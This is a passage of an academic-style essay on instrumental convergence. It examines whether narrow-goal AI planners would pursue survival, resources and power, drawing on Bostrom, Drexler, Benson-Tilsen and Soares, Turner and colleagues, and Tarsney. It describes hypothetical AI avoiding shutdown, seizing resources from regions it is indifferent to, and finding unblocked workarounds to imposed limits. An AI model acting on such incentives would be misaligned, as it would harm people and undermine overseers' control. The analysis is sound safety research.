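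Totschnig's other argument would allow larger changes. He argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal needs support from some higher value, and would adopt only goals it considered valid. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip machine, but also that we can't hope to control a superhuman machine by giving it a goal. This seems to assume too much, because a machine could understand that philosophers ask for reasons behind goals and still choose its actions by counting paperclips. The expected-utility formula includes no check on whether U is justified. Engineers could add one, but they would then also have to decide what the machine accepts as a justification.

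Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the more practical problem that nobody can write down a complicated goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. The machine would therefore have to learn the details. That seems to require a standard for getting them right, and then the standard looks like the real final goal. Petersen's answer is that the machine would adjust its goals and beliefs until they were coherent with one another, without treating any of them as beyond question.

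He then argues that a machine reasoning like this would become ethical. It would see its designers' intentions as part of the same project as its own, much as it sees the plans of its past and future selves, so it would look for the sort of paperclips they wanted. It would also try to reconcile everyone's goals, since it would find no sharp line between its designers' goals and other people's.

The last step of Petersen's argument is the weakest, because two things can differ greatly even when no sharp line divides them, as day and night do. A machine could coherently give its designers' wishes a great deal of weight and a stranger's almost none. Petersen estimates only a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, and concedes that the argument may not apply to goals simple enough to specify exactly. But he is describing something close to what developers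 now do. They mostly train a system on examples and feedback, from which it has to generalise, rather than writing down a final goal. Because such a system learns its goals, it may well end up with some that its makers didn't intend, good or bad.

### Flexible intelligence and a single goal

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goals is unrealistic for any agent that has to deal with the real world. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen bases this view on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possibilities are relevant. A game of chess has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves by Heylighen's count, far too many for any planner to evaluate, and the real world has more possibilities than chess.

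Living things handle this problem because they have many values, such as fear, hunger and dislike of bitter tastes, which direct their attention to what matters. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, avoid it by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they absorb human values along with knowledge. Heylighen expects that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, even if the chemistry worked. He thinks that forcing a system to serve one rigid goal would make it less flexible, and so less intelligent.

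This goes too far as an argument about all possible machines. A planner does need ways to ignore most possibilities, but they don't have to be final goals. Chess programs whose only final goal is to win have beaten the best human players. They use rough estimates of which positions are promising, and keeping their queen is not a final goal. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts tend to work only for one kind of problem. That is a fair point about chess programs, but a system could learn many shortcuts and use them all to make paperclips. A machine also doesn't have to find the best possible plan to be dangerous, as long as its plan is better than ours.

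His argument applies better to language models, which learn many human preferences at the same time as they learn facts, instead of starting with one goal and acquiring others as they become more intelligent. This makes some bizarre plans less likely. Heylighen puts their probability at zero, but I wouldn't, because human writing includes crime novels and plans for wars. Developers also train models by rewarding results, which Heylighen acknowledges can teach a system to exploit loopholes. A language model with one instruction is therefore unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine, because the instruction is only part of what guides it. To predict what else it might value, we would have to look at its training.

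## How one final goal can call for many kinds of action

A machine that never comes to value knitting might still knit if a plan that includes knitting scores higher than any plan without it. When that would happen depends on how planners find their plans. The basic method is means-ends analysis, which a lab exercise from Calvin University traces to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Allen Newell, J. Shaw and Herbert Simon turned it into a computer program, the General Problem Solver, in 1957. They hoped a single program could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem", in the words of the textbook chapter *GPS*. That description had to include every action the program could use.

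### Working back from the goal

A planner can score a few single actions one by one, but plans with many steps are harder to find because most possible actions don't help reach the goal. Russell (2010), in *Classical Planning*, gives the example of buying a particular book online. If every ten-digit ISBN is a possible purchase, the program has ten billion actions to choose from, and without guidance it would have to try them one by one. If it instead starts from the goal of owning that book and looks for an action that achieves it, it finds the right purchase immediately.

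To work backwards like this, the planner needs to know each action's effects and its preconditions, which are the things that must already be true before the planner can take the action. It starts with the goal, finds an action that would achieve it, and puts that action's preconditions on the list in place of the goal. Then it does the same for each precondition, until everything on the list is already true. In symbols,

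g′ = (g − ADD(a)) ∪ PRECOND(a)

Here g is the list of things that must be true, ADD(a) is what action a makes true, PRECOND(a) is what a requires, and g′ is the list of things that must be true just before a. Anything in g′ that isn't true yet becomes a sub-goal.

Norvig's *gps1.lisp* (1991) gives a small version of the General Problem Solver the single goal of getting a son to school. Driving him there requires a working car. If the car needs a new battery, the repair shop has to install one, and to do that it must know about the problem and have been paid. Telling the shop requires a phone call, and finding its number requires a phone book. Kjellerstrand's *GPS School problem in Picat* lists the full plan, which is to look up the number, phone the shop, explain the problem, pay, have the battery installed and drive the son to school.

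Only the last of these six steps involves the son or the school. If the car already works, the same program with the same goal produces a one-step plan. If the car needs a battery and there is no phone book, the program finds no plan, because none of its other actions produces a phone number.

Planning programs select actions by their effects, not by whether they are about the final goal. In Russell's definition, an action is relevant if at least one of its effects matches a goal on the program's current list and none of them undoes another goal on it. The list changes as the program works backwards from the final goal, so phoning a repair shop is irrelevant to "son at school" but relevant to the subgoal "shop knows the problem".

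Russell reports that most planning systems at the time searched forwards, using rough estimates of how far each situation was from the goal, because good estimates are harder to find for a backward search. But the direction of the search doesn't affect which plans would work, so a thorough enough forward search would also find the phone call.

### A parcel and a toll bridge

Norvig's program doesn't use probabilities, so it can't weigh a likely success against an unlikely one. A maximiser does. Suppose a delivery robot wants only to get a parcel to its address by noon, and the route crosses a toll bridge. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, so the expected utility of each plan is simply its chance of success. With invented numbers, the chances are:

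| Toll | Drive at once | Knit a scarf, then drive |
|---|---|---|
| Payable in coins | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Payable only in scarves | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the bridge takes coins, knitting only uses up time, so the robot drives at once. When it takes only scarves, driving at once succeeds only if the toll-keeper is in a generous mood or a long detour is clear. Knitting still uses up time and the toll-keeper might reject a badly made scarf, but the robot knits because knitting raises the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.80.

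The robot has the same goal in both cases and places no value on scarves. If the toll office went back to accepting coins while the robot was knitting, the robot would leave the scarf unfinished and drive off.

The robot may not know which rule applies. Let q be the probability it gives to the toll being payable only in scarves. Then

EU(drive) = 0.90(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.90 − 0.70q

EU(knit) = 0.85(1 − q) + 0.80q = 0.85 − 0.05q

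These are equal when q is 1/13, or about 0.077, so the robot knits whenever it thinks there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that it will need a scarf. When its estimate is only just above that, it will knit a scarf but on most mornings pay in coins, and someone watching might reasonably conclude that it enjoys knitting.

With more options, the robot may again choose not to knit. If a shop next to the depot sells scarves, and buying one first gives a 0.88 chance of success, the robot buys a scarf. Or suppose there is no shop and q is 0.5, so knitting scores 0.825. The robot could phone the toll office and then choose the better plan for whichever rule applies. The time lost lowers the score by 0.01, so phoning scores (0.90 + 0.80)/2 − 0.01 = 0.84, and the robot phones.

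Showing that an odd action would help is not enough to predict that the machine will take it, because the machine may have a better way of getting the same help. Sceptics are right to raise this objection to specific predictions. It is a weaker objection to the general claim that the machine will do *something* outside its subject, since buying a scarf and phoning the toll office aren't about parcels either.

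A toll payable in scarves is a contrived example of a fact that makes an unrelated action useful. In most real cases, the action is mundane. A machine may need to pay a bill, fill in a form or ask someone for a password. Some means, such as money, are useful for so many goals that they need separate treatment.

The change from driving to knitting is also close to what some researchers mean by agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In its simplest example, a mouse on ice chooses between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses three times out of four, and otherwise slips to the other one. There is a 0.9 chance that the cheese is on the right, so choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting it, and choosing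 left gives 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse knows, it chooses left, because it still wants the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

This definition is stricter than the usual one. It excludes thermostats, as well as many trained systems once their training is over. A delivery robot trained only in places where bridges take coins might keep offering coins at the scarf bridge. Kenton and colleagues count the whole training process as the agent in such cases, because retraining would produce a different robot. Today's language models are more flexible, since you can often change what they do by telling them that the rules have changed.

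### A bomb, a missile, a chess program and a general planner

Comparing different machines gives the same result. All four machines here have one purpose, but they differ in what they can do, what they can represent and how far they search.

A bomb with a timer has one action, no model of its surroundings and no alternatives to compare, so it is doubtful that it has a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) point out that people use a gun for a purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. They contrast it with a torpedo that seeks its target.

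A homing missile works more like the torpedo. It senses how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error, which engineers call negative feedback. It may turn left, climb and then turn right, so even this simple machine does different things for one goal, though all it can do is steer. Rosenblueth and colleagues explain that a machine's senses and internal organisation both limit what it can predict. A bloodhound following a scent doesn't predict where its quarry is heading, because smell gives it information only about distance. A cat chasing a mouse predicts the mouse's path, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. A missile that could do all this would still be unable to represent a toll bridge or to knit.

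A chess program that searches many moves ahead may give up its queen, which looks like the opposite of winning, because it has found that this leads to checkmate nine moves later. But its plans still consist only of chess moves. *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem*, a LessWrong-style essay, imagines giving a game-playing program a thousand times more data and computing power. It argues that a Go program would get much better at Go but still couldn't represent the idea of someone turning it off. That seems right as long as the extra training is also only about Go, because a deeper search in a model that covers only the game can find better moves but not new kinds of action.

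A general planner can connect one subject with another. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a chess move that wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets someone to the supermarket for milk. A machine whose only goal is to get milk therefore has a reason to study chess openings, though a weak one, because there are easier ways to get milk. A planner that can follow the chain can compare it with those easier ways.

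| Machine | Its one purpose | Available actions | Model of the world | Depth of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Explode at noon | Explode | None | None |
| Homing missile | Reach a target | Steer | The target's position and perhaps its path | A short way ahead |
| Chess program | Win a game | Legal moves | The board | Many moves |
| General planner | Deliver a parcel | Whatever its tools allow | Whatever it has learned about | Many steps, across subjects |

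The bomb and the planner each have one goal, so the number of goals can't explain why the bomb does so much less. If the bomb had a second goal, such as keeping its casing dry, it still couldn't do anything except explode. A general planner with the bomb's goal, an explosion at noon, could still phone a supplier, apply for a permit or knit scarves to pay a toll. The bomb doesn't knit because it has no arms, no model of tolls and no way to search for a plan.

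A machine will use knitting as a means to another goal only if it can knit, knows how knitting would help, and plans far enough ahead. A robot with arms and yarn won't knit for a toll-keeper if it has never learned what tolls are, or if it knows about tolls but considers only its next movement. Designers can therefore prevent this use of knitting by removing any one of the three conditions.

Knowing a machine's narrow goal helps us predict the result more than the actions it will take. Arbital notes that when we face a much stronger chess player, we can be surer that it will win than that it will make any particular move. Similarly, if a robot's goal is to deliver a parcel by noon and it is good at its job, we can expect the parcel to arrive on time, but we might not guess how the robot will spend the morning.

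### Limits that designers can build in

A short list of allowed actions limits a machine most directly. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes an agent, built on a language model, that plays a game about scientific discovery. Its instructions require exactly one action per turn, and the action's name must be on a list of valid actions, such as moving in a direction or teleporting to an object. The underlying model has learned about many things besides the game, but it can't act on them there if the game's software rejects everything that isn't on the list.

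The length of a list of permitted actions is a poor guide to how restrictive it is. A keyboard has only about a hundred keys, but people have used it to write novels and to steal from banks. If the list contains "run this code", that entry alone covers almost everything a computer can do. A list that rules out one method may also leave another that is nearly as good. For example, a robot whose owner takes away its knitting needles might crochet instead. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

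The official list of a machine's actions sometimes also leaves out things that the machine does physically. A chess program outputs only moves, but choosing a move takes memory, and when a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may shut down other programs. If the chess program then had more memory and won more games, training could reinforce the way of searching that led to this, although the chess program contains no information about other programs. A cap on memory would prevent this unlikely accident, but it would be a limit on the machine's resources, which a list of legal moves doesn't provide.

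A planner with a short time horizon counts only what happens within a fixed period, say the next ten minutes. If a scarf takes forty minutes to knit, starting one brings no benefit within that period. A delivery an hour away doesn't count either, so the robot's makers would have to give it credit for short-term progress, such as getting closer to the address. The short horizon would then prevent the knitting by making the robot worse at its job, because the robot would drive up to the scarf bridge and fail four times out of five.

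A machine that plans only a short way ahead can still carry out long plans if it learned its behaviour from results. Arbital describes a system that plays the video game Pong by repeating movements that won in the past, without predicting anything. If engineers trained a robot on thousands of deliveries and rewarded it whenever the parcel arrived, it might learn to knit every morning without looking ahead. To prevent this, the designers would need to shorten the period over which training gives rewards as well as the period over which the finished robot plans.

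Designers can also limit what a machine knows. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from early 2025, Mateusz suggests a laboratory assistant that can read the scientific literature, search for possible drugs and test them on cells, but is poor at modelling human psychology and can't copy itself to other computers. The aim is a system good enough at some things to be very useful and bad enough at others to be safe. How well this works depends on whether the useful abilities can be separated from the dangerous ones. They seem separable in this example, since testing a drug on cells doesn't require persuasion, but they would be harder to separate in a machine that negotiates contracts.

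### Separate services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of separate services rather than a single agent with goals of its own. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a book, designing an engine or checking another service's work. Some would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could eventually do anything a general agent could.

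Engineers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, so neither can do the other's job well. Drexler expected AI systems to be specialised in the same way, with developers doing the maximising. If developers penalise a system for using time and computing power, and for unwanted effects outside its task, then harder optimisation should remove any abilities it doesn't need, including the ability to plan outside the task. Its components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

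Drexler thought that a service could have broad knowledge. Translating well, for example, requires knowledge of sport, chemistry, history and how people behave. But a translation system can have all this knowledge and still only turn one piece of text into another.

Drexler, too, accepted that a narrow goal can lead to wide-ranging plans. He recalled the AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible chess could have a reason to turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. His own example was a system with internet access and the single objective of getting as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price would fall and then spread false news or crash a power grid. But Drexler claimed that people could get what they wanted from AI without building systems like this.

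To deliver the parcel, a company might use one service that chooses routes, one that drives and one that pays tolls. None of these services has the goal of delivering the parcel by noon, so when the bridge doesn't take coins, none of them works out that a scarf would help. The toll service reports that it can't pay, and a person decides what to do.

*Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* makes a similar argument with fewer parts. One AI proposes actions for a robot, and another, trained separately, rejects any that would disable the robot's off switch. The first AI may have a goal, but according to the essay the combination doesn't. A reader objected that the second AI would have to predict the results of the proposed actions as well as the first AI does, or it could miss a plan that left the switch visible but useless. The objection is serious if the proposals are clever.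 The author replied that even a checker less capable than a human would be useful, because it could check every action in real time.

These arguments make it plausible, but not certain, that parts with narrow tasks would often form no plans for the whole. Somebody has to coordinate the services, and if customers don't want a phone call every time a bridge changes its rules, the company will want to automate the coordination too. Drexler included coordination among the services. But a coordinating service that has the goal of delivering the parcel, and can call on any other service, has a great many available actions. It is close to being a general planner that acts through other programs. Drexler accepted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

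A more practical reply is that people will pay for systems with wider scope. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a sympathetic response to Drexler, imagines a paperclip service that studies past methods and suggests a plan to a human, who then makes paperclips 10 per cent more efficiently. A general agent could do better, which the review takes as a sign that there will be pressure to build one. The review adds that problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, would require something like common sense. Drexler answered that customers want results, whatever sort of system produces them, and that a service could have common sense without being an agent. This may be true, but it leaves out the work of supervision. A customer who has to approve each step is doing part of the job, so a system that needs no approval will often be worth more.

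Mateusz wrote that by early 2025 the largest AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were not interested in systems that were safe because they were limited.

### Narrow tasks for general models

Drexler's forecast that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path" is now out of date. It looked safe in 2019, when translation programs and Go programs were separate systems and few people saw any reason to combine them. In late 2026, people use the same general model to translate a letter, plan a journey and write software. The argument from cost didn't account for how well one model's abilities would support each other, or for developers being able to spread the cost of training it over millions of different tasks. Specialised systems still exist, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but someone who wants a small job done is now likely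 to give it to a general model.

Such a model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, describes an agent as a language model together with its context (the information it has received) and its tools. The agent chooses each action according to

a_t ~ π(· | G, T, C_{t−1})

where a_t is the action at step t, G is the goal, T is the set of available tools, C_{t−1} is the context before that step, and π is the policy, which gives the probability of each possible action. The goal and the tools are separate terms. Someone can replace "analyse this set of galaxies" with "correct the spelling in this file" and leave the tools exactly as they were.

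In 2019 a machine given a narrow task could usually do little else, so people could roughly infer its abilities from the task. They no longer can. An agent whose only task is to book a restaurant table may have a web browser, an email account, a payment card and the ability to run code. If the restaurant accepts bookings only from members of its wine club, the agent can join the club. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do things like this in practice, and their training may hold them back even when the task doesn't.

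Operators can still restrict what an agent does, as the discovery game shows. Mateusz points out that a model's abilities can grow when developers build it into a larger system and shrink when they monitor or filter what it does, so its abilities depend on the whole system. An operator who wants an agent that only books tables could take away its email account and its ability to run code, and set a spending limit on the card. It is harder to take away the browser, which the agent needs to reach the restaurant but could also use to reach shops, banks and other people's computers.

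## Which means most goals share, and how far they would be pursued

Agents that book restaurant tables, order wire, look up toll rules or read about galaxies all need a web browser. Knitting helps with few goals, but some means help with almost any. If machines have reason to seek those means whatever their purpose, we can predict some of what a machine will do outside its subject without knowing what that subject is. Many critics accept that such means exist, but they disagree with the people who warn about AI over how much of them a machine would seek and who would lose out as a result.

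### Survival, knowledge and resources

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their goals and gather resources, unless their makers took steps to prevent it. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom, who took up the idea in 2012, thinks "drive" is an unhelpful word because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. Most people file their tax returns because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

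Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that achieving certain sub-goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Survival is the simplest case. A robot that has to deliver a parcel on Thursday has a reason to avoid being scrapped on Wednesday, even if U gives no value to the robot's existence. That reason is only as strong as the robot's contribution to the goal. If an identical robot would take over the round, scrapping the first would do the goal very little harm. Bostrom thinks that software able to copy itself may not much need to protect any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing the goal.

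Knowledge and intelligence help because they lead to better choices, as phoning the toll office did. In the standard formal model, information is worth the difference it makes to the expected utility of the agent's best choice. Free information never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it, but a fact that changes no decision is worth nothing. A paperclip machine therefore has no reason to study everything, and one that can get reliable expert advice may not need to be very clever itself. Bostrom's example of a limited need for intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

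Almost any project uses matter, energy and computing time, and better technology gets more out of them. People often pile up wealth for status, which would not matter to a machine with no rivals to impress. Bostrom argues that such a machine could still have reason to gather more than a modest supply, even if its goals concerned only a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could use material from elsewhere to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to strengthen the planet's defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but would also take less effort to obtain. Once the machine could launch a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, collecting material from a large part of the universe would take little more effort than building the first spacecraft.

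This argument assumes that expansion takes little effort. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent without the necessary technology may often find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort, and that the same may be true of an agent competing with others of similar power. A delivery robot in a town full of other people's property is in roughly that position.

### An agent that cares about one region

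*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent whose goals concern only some parts of the world. The model is the closest thing to a formal answer to the claim that a machine with a narrow goal will act only on the things that goal concerns.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its utility is

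U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent gives to that state. Out of all the plans it has the resources to carry out, the agent follows one with the highest total.

A machine with a narrow goal is indifferent to what happens in nearly all regions, so Uᵢ is constant for each of them. Its only possible reason to act in one of these regions is to collect resources it can use in a region that matters to its goal.

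Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its utility depends on the number of 1s in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the agent cares only about its home region, which contains 0000, and a neighbouring region contains 1011. If the agent uses only its home region, it can at best burn two of the bits there and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns the four neighbouring bits instead, it can turn all four home bits into 1s, for a utility of 4, so its best plan destroys the neighbouring region.

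The general theorem has the same structure. Suppose the agent could gain more resources than it uses by collecting them from a region it is indifferent to, as solar panels can return more energy than it took to make them. If those resources would let it reach a higher utility than any plan that takes nothing from the region, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

Caring a little about the neighbouring region may not be enough to protect it. In the example, burning the neighbouring bits raises the utility of the home region by 2, so an agent that valued leaving them alone at less than 2 would still burn at least some of them.

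The theorem also requires the resources to be useful. If the home region started as 0011, the agent would need only two units of energy. It would burn two of the neighbouring bits and have no reason either to burn or to spare the other two. So the model shows clearly whether the agent goes outside its subject, but how much the agent takes depends on how much it can use.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to the hope that a very powerful machine would leave people alone. An average square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Anyone who claims that a machine indifferent to us would ignore this energy has to show that it would lose more by collecting it than it would gain. Pointing out that space holds far more energy isn't enough, because the machine could take both.

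Others have argued that trade and cooperation are useful for most goals too, so intelligent machines would behave well. In the model, the agent trades only when it can gain more that way than by force. This is reassuring about machines weaker than the people they deal with, but not about much stronger ones.

The model leaves out a lot. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real system does. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so the inhabitants of a plundered region can't retaliate by damaging the home region.

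These omissions matter a lot for predicting what a particular machine will do, but less for the argument about narrow goals. That argument depends on the premise that actions outside a goal's subject do nothing to advance it. One consistent example is enough to show that this premise doesn't follow from the goal being narrow.

### Counting goals at a fork

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many possible goals make a given choice the best one. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding them. The model has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state.

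A small example shows how the theorem works. A machine at a fork can turn left or right. Turning left takes it to a single end state, where it stays forever. Turning right lets it choose which of three other end states to stay in. Suppose the end states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the machine tries to maximize its long-run average reward.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. In 6 of them the reward of 4 is on the left, and in the other 18 it is on the right. If all four end states are equally likely to be best, turning right is correct for three goals in four, even though none of these goals includes a reward for having a choice.

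The proof pairs each goal that favours left with a separate partner that favours right. If a goal makes the left end state best, swapping that state's reward with the reward of one particular end state on the right produces a goal that makes turning right best. Goals that favour left therefore cannot outnumber those that favour right. Since there are two more end states on the right, some goals that favour right have no partner.

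The size of the majority depends on the sort of goal we start with. The table lists four sets of rewards and the number of ways to distribute each over the end states.

| Rewards | Ways to distribute them | Right is better | Both are equally good | Left is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 24 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

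Right never has the lower count, as the theorem guarantees. But in the last row, where three of the four end states fully satisfy the goal, the machine has no reason to prefer the side with more options in three cases out of four. Many narrow goals are like this. If a goal is only about a parcel reaching its address, most of the ways the rest of the world could turn out are equally good.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to switching a machine off, which researchers often represent as an end state that leads nowhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who survives can go on to thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards, including many unrelated to the game's real score, the best long-run policy avoids being caught. This result depends on the machine pursuing long-run reward. A machine that counts only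 the next state's reward has no general reason to prefer the choice that leaves more options.

They also define power, as the average over possible goals of how well an agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the left end state has a power of 1/2. The junction on the right has a power of 3/4, because the highest of three random numbers is usually higher than a single one.

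The theorem counts goals, so it can't be used to work out what any particular goal requires. A machine whose best outcome is on the left will turn left however many end states there are on the right. The theorem also doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that avoid the problem.

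Keeping options open can also be harmless or even good for us. If a robot is crossing a room with a vase in it, most goals favour not breaking the vase straight away, because the robot can't unbreak it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### When more power helps any goal

Both models make fairly specific assumptions, one about regions and resources, the other about rewards that an agent collects step by step. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to avoid them. His agents maximise expected utility as they face a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. To represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike and can't rule out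 any utility function in advance, and the agent almost surely prefers some outcomes to others.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent like this must choose between two positions, one of which offers more of something, such as money or power.

- The thing is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the position with more of it.
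- It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose that position.
- It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

Tarsney uses "power" to mean the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. An example with two outcomes, A and B, shows how the strengths differ. Suppose a machine can make the probability of A anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and B happens if A doesn't. An upgrade that raises the upper limit to 0.9 helps a machine that prefers A and makes no difference to one that prefers B. A random agent is therefore more likely than not to choose the upgrade, but isn't certain to. If the upgrade also lowers the bottom limit to 0.1, it helps every machine that prefers either outcome, so this kind of power is absolutely convergent.

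Survival fits this account well because it normally adds possibilities without removing any. A destroyed agent has no more choices, while a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed. The same goes for free information, which an agent can always ignore. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because assuming that they help with every possible end is an idealisation.

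One could object that this makes the thesis true by definition, because an ability gained without giving anything up never hurts. Tarsney replies that we can also learn from the results something about what agents would give up. In the example, the wider range raises the probability of the machine's preferred outcome from 0.8 to 0.9, so the machine would accept a small enough risk to get the upgrade.

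The main limit on these results is that real choices usually involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions, by power or anything else, can be convergent even in the weak sense. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, which we can call a veto and a boost. With four outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

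An agent that wants only to avoid a single disaster should take the veto. If the disaster has a utility of 0 and every other outcome has a utility of 1, the veto gives an expected utility of 1 and the boost gives 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should take the boost, which gives 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the veto. Which position is more powerful depends on the goal, so we can't predict what an agent will choose if we know nothing about its goals.

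This gap matters less if a machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That power would include every veto and every boost, and most maximisers would find it attractive unless the alternative was already very good or the attempt would mean giving up a lot. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get near absolute power and trying to is dangerous. In such a world, the thesis might be of little use for predicting what machines will do.

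One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping someone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example of a machine and a human population that want the same sunlight.

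### How much is enough

Bostrom's thesis is about what would raise an agent's chance of success, so it needs a baseline for comparison. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that the frightening conclusion depends on leaving this baseline vague.

Sharadin concludes that we should always name the alternative and say that one action *rather than* another promotes a goal, because the obvious comparisons all fail in some cases. For example, one test is whether an action makes success more likely than doing nothing would. This test fails for a job applicant who is sure to get the post as long as they don't pester the department. Doing nothing promotes their goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing.

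Sharadin illustrates the difference this makes with a man called Brett. Whatever Brett's goals are, cooking and eating people would almost certainly promote them better than cooking and eating poison. Brett sounds terrifying if we leave out the comparison with poison, but the full claim gives us no reason to worry about him unless he is likely to have to choose between the two.

Almost any goal is easier for a machine to achieve with an extreme amount of resources than with none, but few machines will have to choose between those two. The worry that machines will be dangerous depends on the claim that an extreme amount is better than a moderate amount, which is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

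This is a good objection to any claim that almost every goal calls for unlimited resources, but not to the basic theory, in which a maximiser already compares each plan with all the others. If moderate resources are just as good and extreme ones take more effort to get, the plan to get extreme resources has a lower expected utility. A robot doesn't knit when knitting is useless for the same reason.

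Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Getting rich doesn't bring the world any closer to one in which someone has counted all the grains of sand on a beach, so on this account it doesn't promote the goal of counting them. But by the same reasoning, picking up the car keys doesn't promote the goal of having chocolate, so the account leaves out the kind of usefulness that the dispute is about. Sharadin accepts that adding an action's effect on the chance of success brings back the earlier problem of what to compare that chance with.

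Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are harder for Sharadin to deal with, because more computers would always produce more digits. Sharadin replies, correctly, that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. But the goals that matter are the ones people give to machines, and someone could plausibly ask a machine to "make as much profit as possible".

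The better reply is that extreme resources may be useful for an open-ended goal, but trying to get them is difficult and can go badly wrong. How much this matters depends on the goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two machines can each settle for moderate resources or try to seize extreme ones, and a machine that tries and fails achieves nothing.

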